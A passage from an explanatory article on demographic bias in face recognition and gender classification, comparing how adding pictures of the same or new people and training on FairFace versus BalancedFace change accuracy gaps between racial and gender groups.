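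The number of pictures of each person also affects accuracy. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each racial group and ten pictures of each person. They then added 12,500 pictures from one group, either as five more pictures of each person already in the set or as ten pictures each of 1,250 new people. Adding pictures of the same people gave the larger improvement in 15 of the 16 combinations of added group and tested group. Adding pictures of white people in this way improved recognition of African faces about as much as recognition of white faces. Two datasets with the same share of pictures from each group can therefore produce networks that differ in how well they recognise faces from each group.

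### Why gender classification may respond differently

Rebalancing has had more visible success in gender classification. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, combined FairFace with other collections to make BalancedFace, a dataset designed to have equal numbers of faces in 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They trained the same classifier separately on FairFace and on BalancedFace. The table shows the share of each group whose gender each version labelled correctly.

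| | Women, FairFace | Women, BalancedFace | Men, FairFace | Men, BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 65.0% | 72.1% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| White | 79.2% | 78.5% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| East Asian | 84.5% | 81.0% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 80.7% | 79.0% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 75.5% | 77.3% | 76.1% | 78.0% |

The gap between the best and worst racial groups fell from 19.5 points to 8.9 among women, but only from 7.9 to 6.5 among men. FairFace already had similar numbers of faces from each racial group, so its results are another case in which error rates differed between groups despite balanced data.

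Bahiru and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell slightly and consider the loss worthwhile. However, they seem to have tested each classifier on pictures held back from its own dataset, so the test pictures changed along with the training pictures. That could have affected both the narrower gap and the lost accuracy. The BalancedFace results include children under three, who are missing from the FairFace results and whom the classifier labelled correctly only 68% of the time. If women's and men's figures are averaged within each racial group, four of the five groups did slightly better with BalancedFace.

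The changes for women and men often went in opposite directions. With FairFace, the classifier was biased towards classifying Black people as men and East Asian people as women, and both biases were weaker with BalancedFace. Gender classification divides faces into two categories, and if a classifier uses the same dividing line for every group, that line is a compromise between the groups. Adding more Black women to the training data can move the line directly, but this makes the classifier somewhat less accurate for Black men or other groups.

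A recognition network has to separate people who were not in its training data, rather than sort faces into two fixed categories, so it needs to learn which details distinguish one person from another. Many of those details are useful across groups, which would explain why training on white faces could improve a network's recognition of Asian faces more than training on the available Asian pictures did. Adding new people also gives the network new lookalikes to learn from, since 100 people form 4,950 pairs and 200 people form 19,900, whereas giving extra weight to the same people adds none.

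Gender classification and face recognition also differ in which errors count. A gender classifier that mislabels one woman in four makes mistakes on ordinary faces, so a general improvement for women in that group is likely to reduce them. False matches in recognition come from the few pairs of different people that the system scores as most alike, and a general improvement may still leave large differences between groups there. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it by training both kinds of system on the same mixes of faces.
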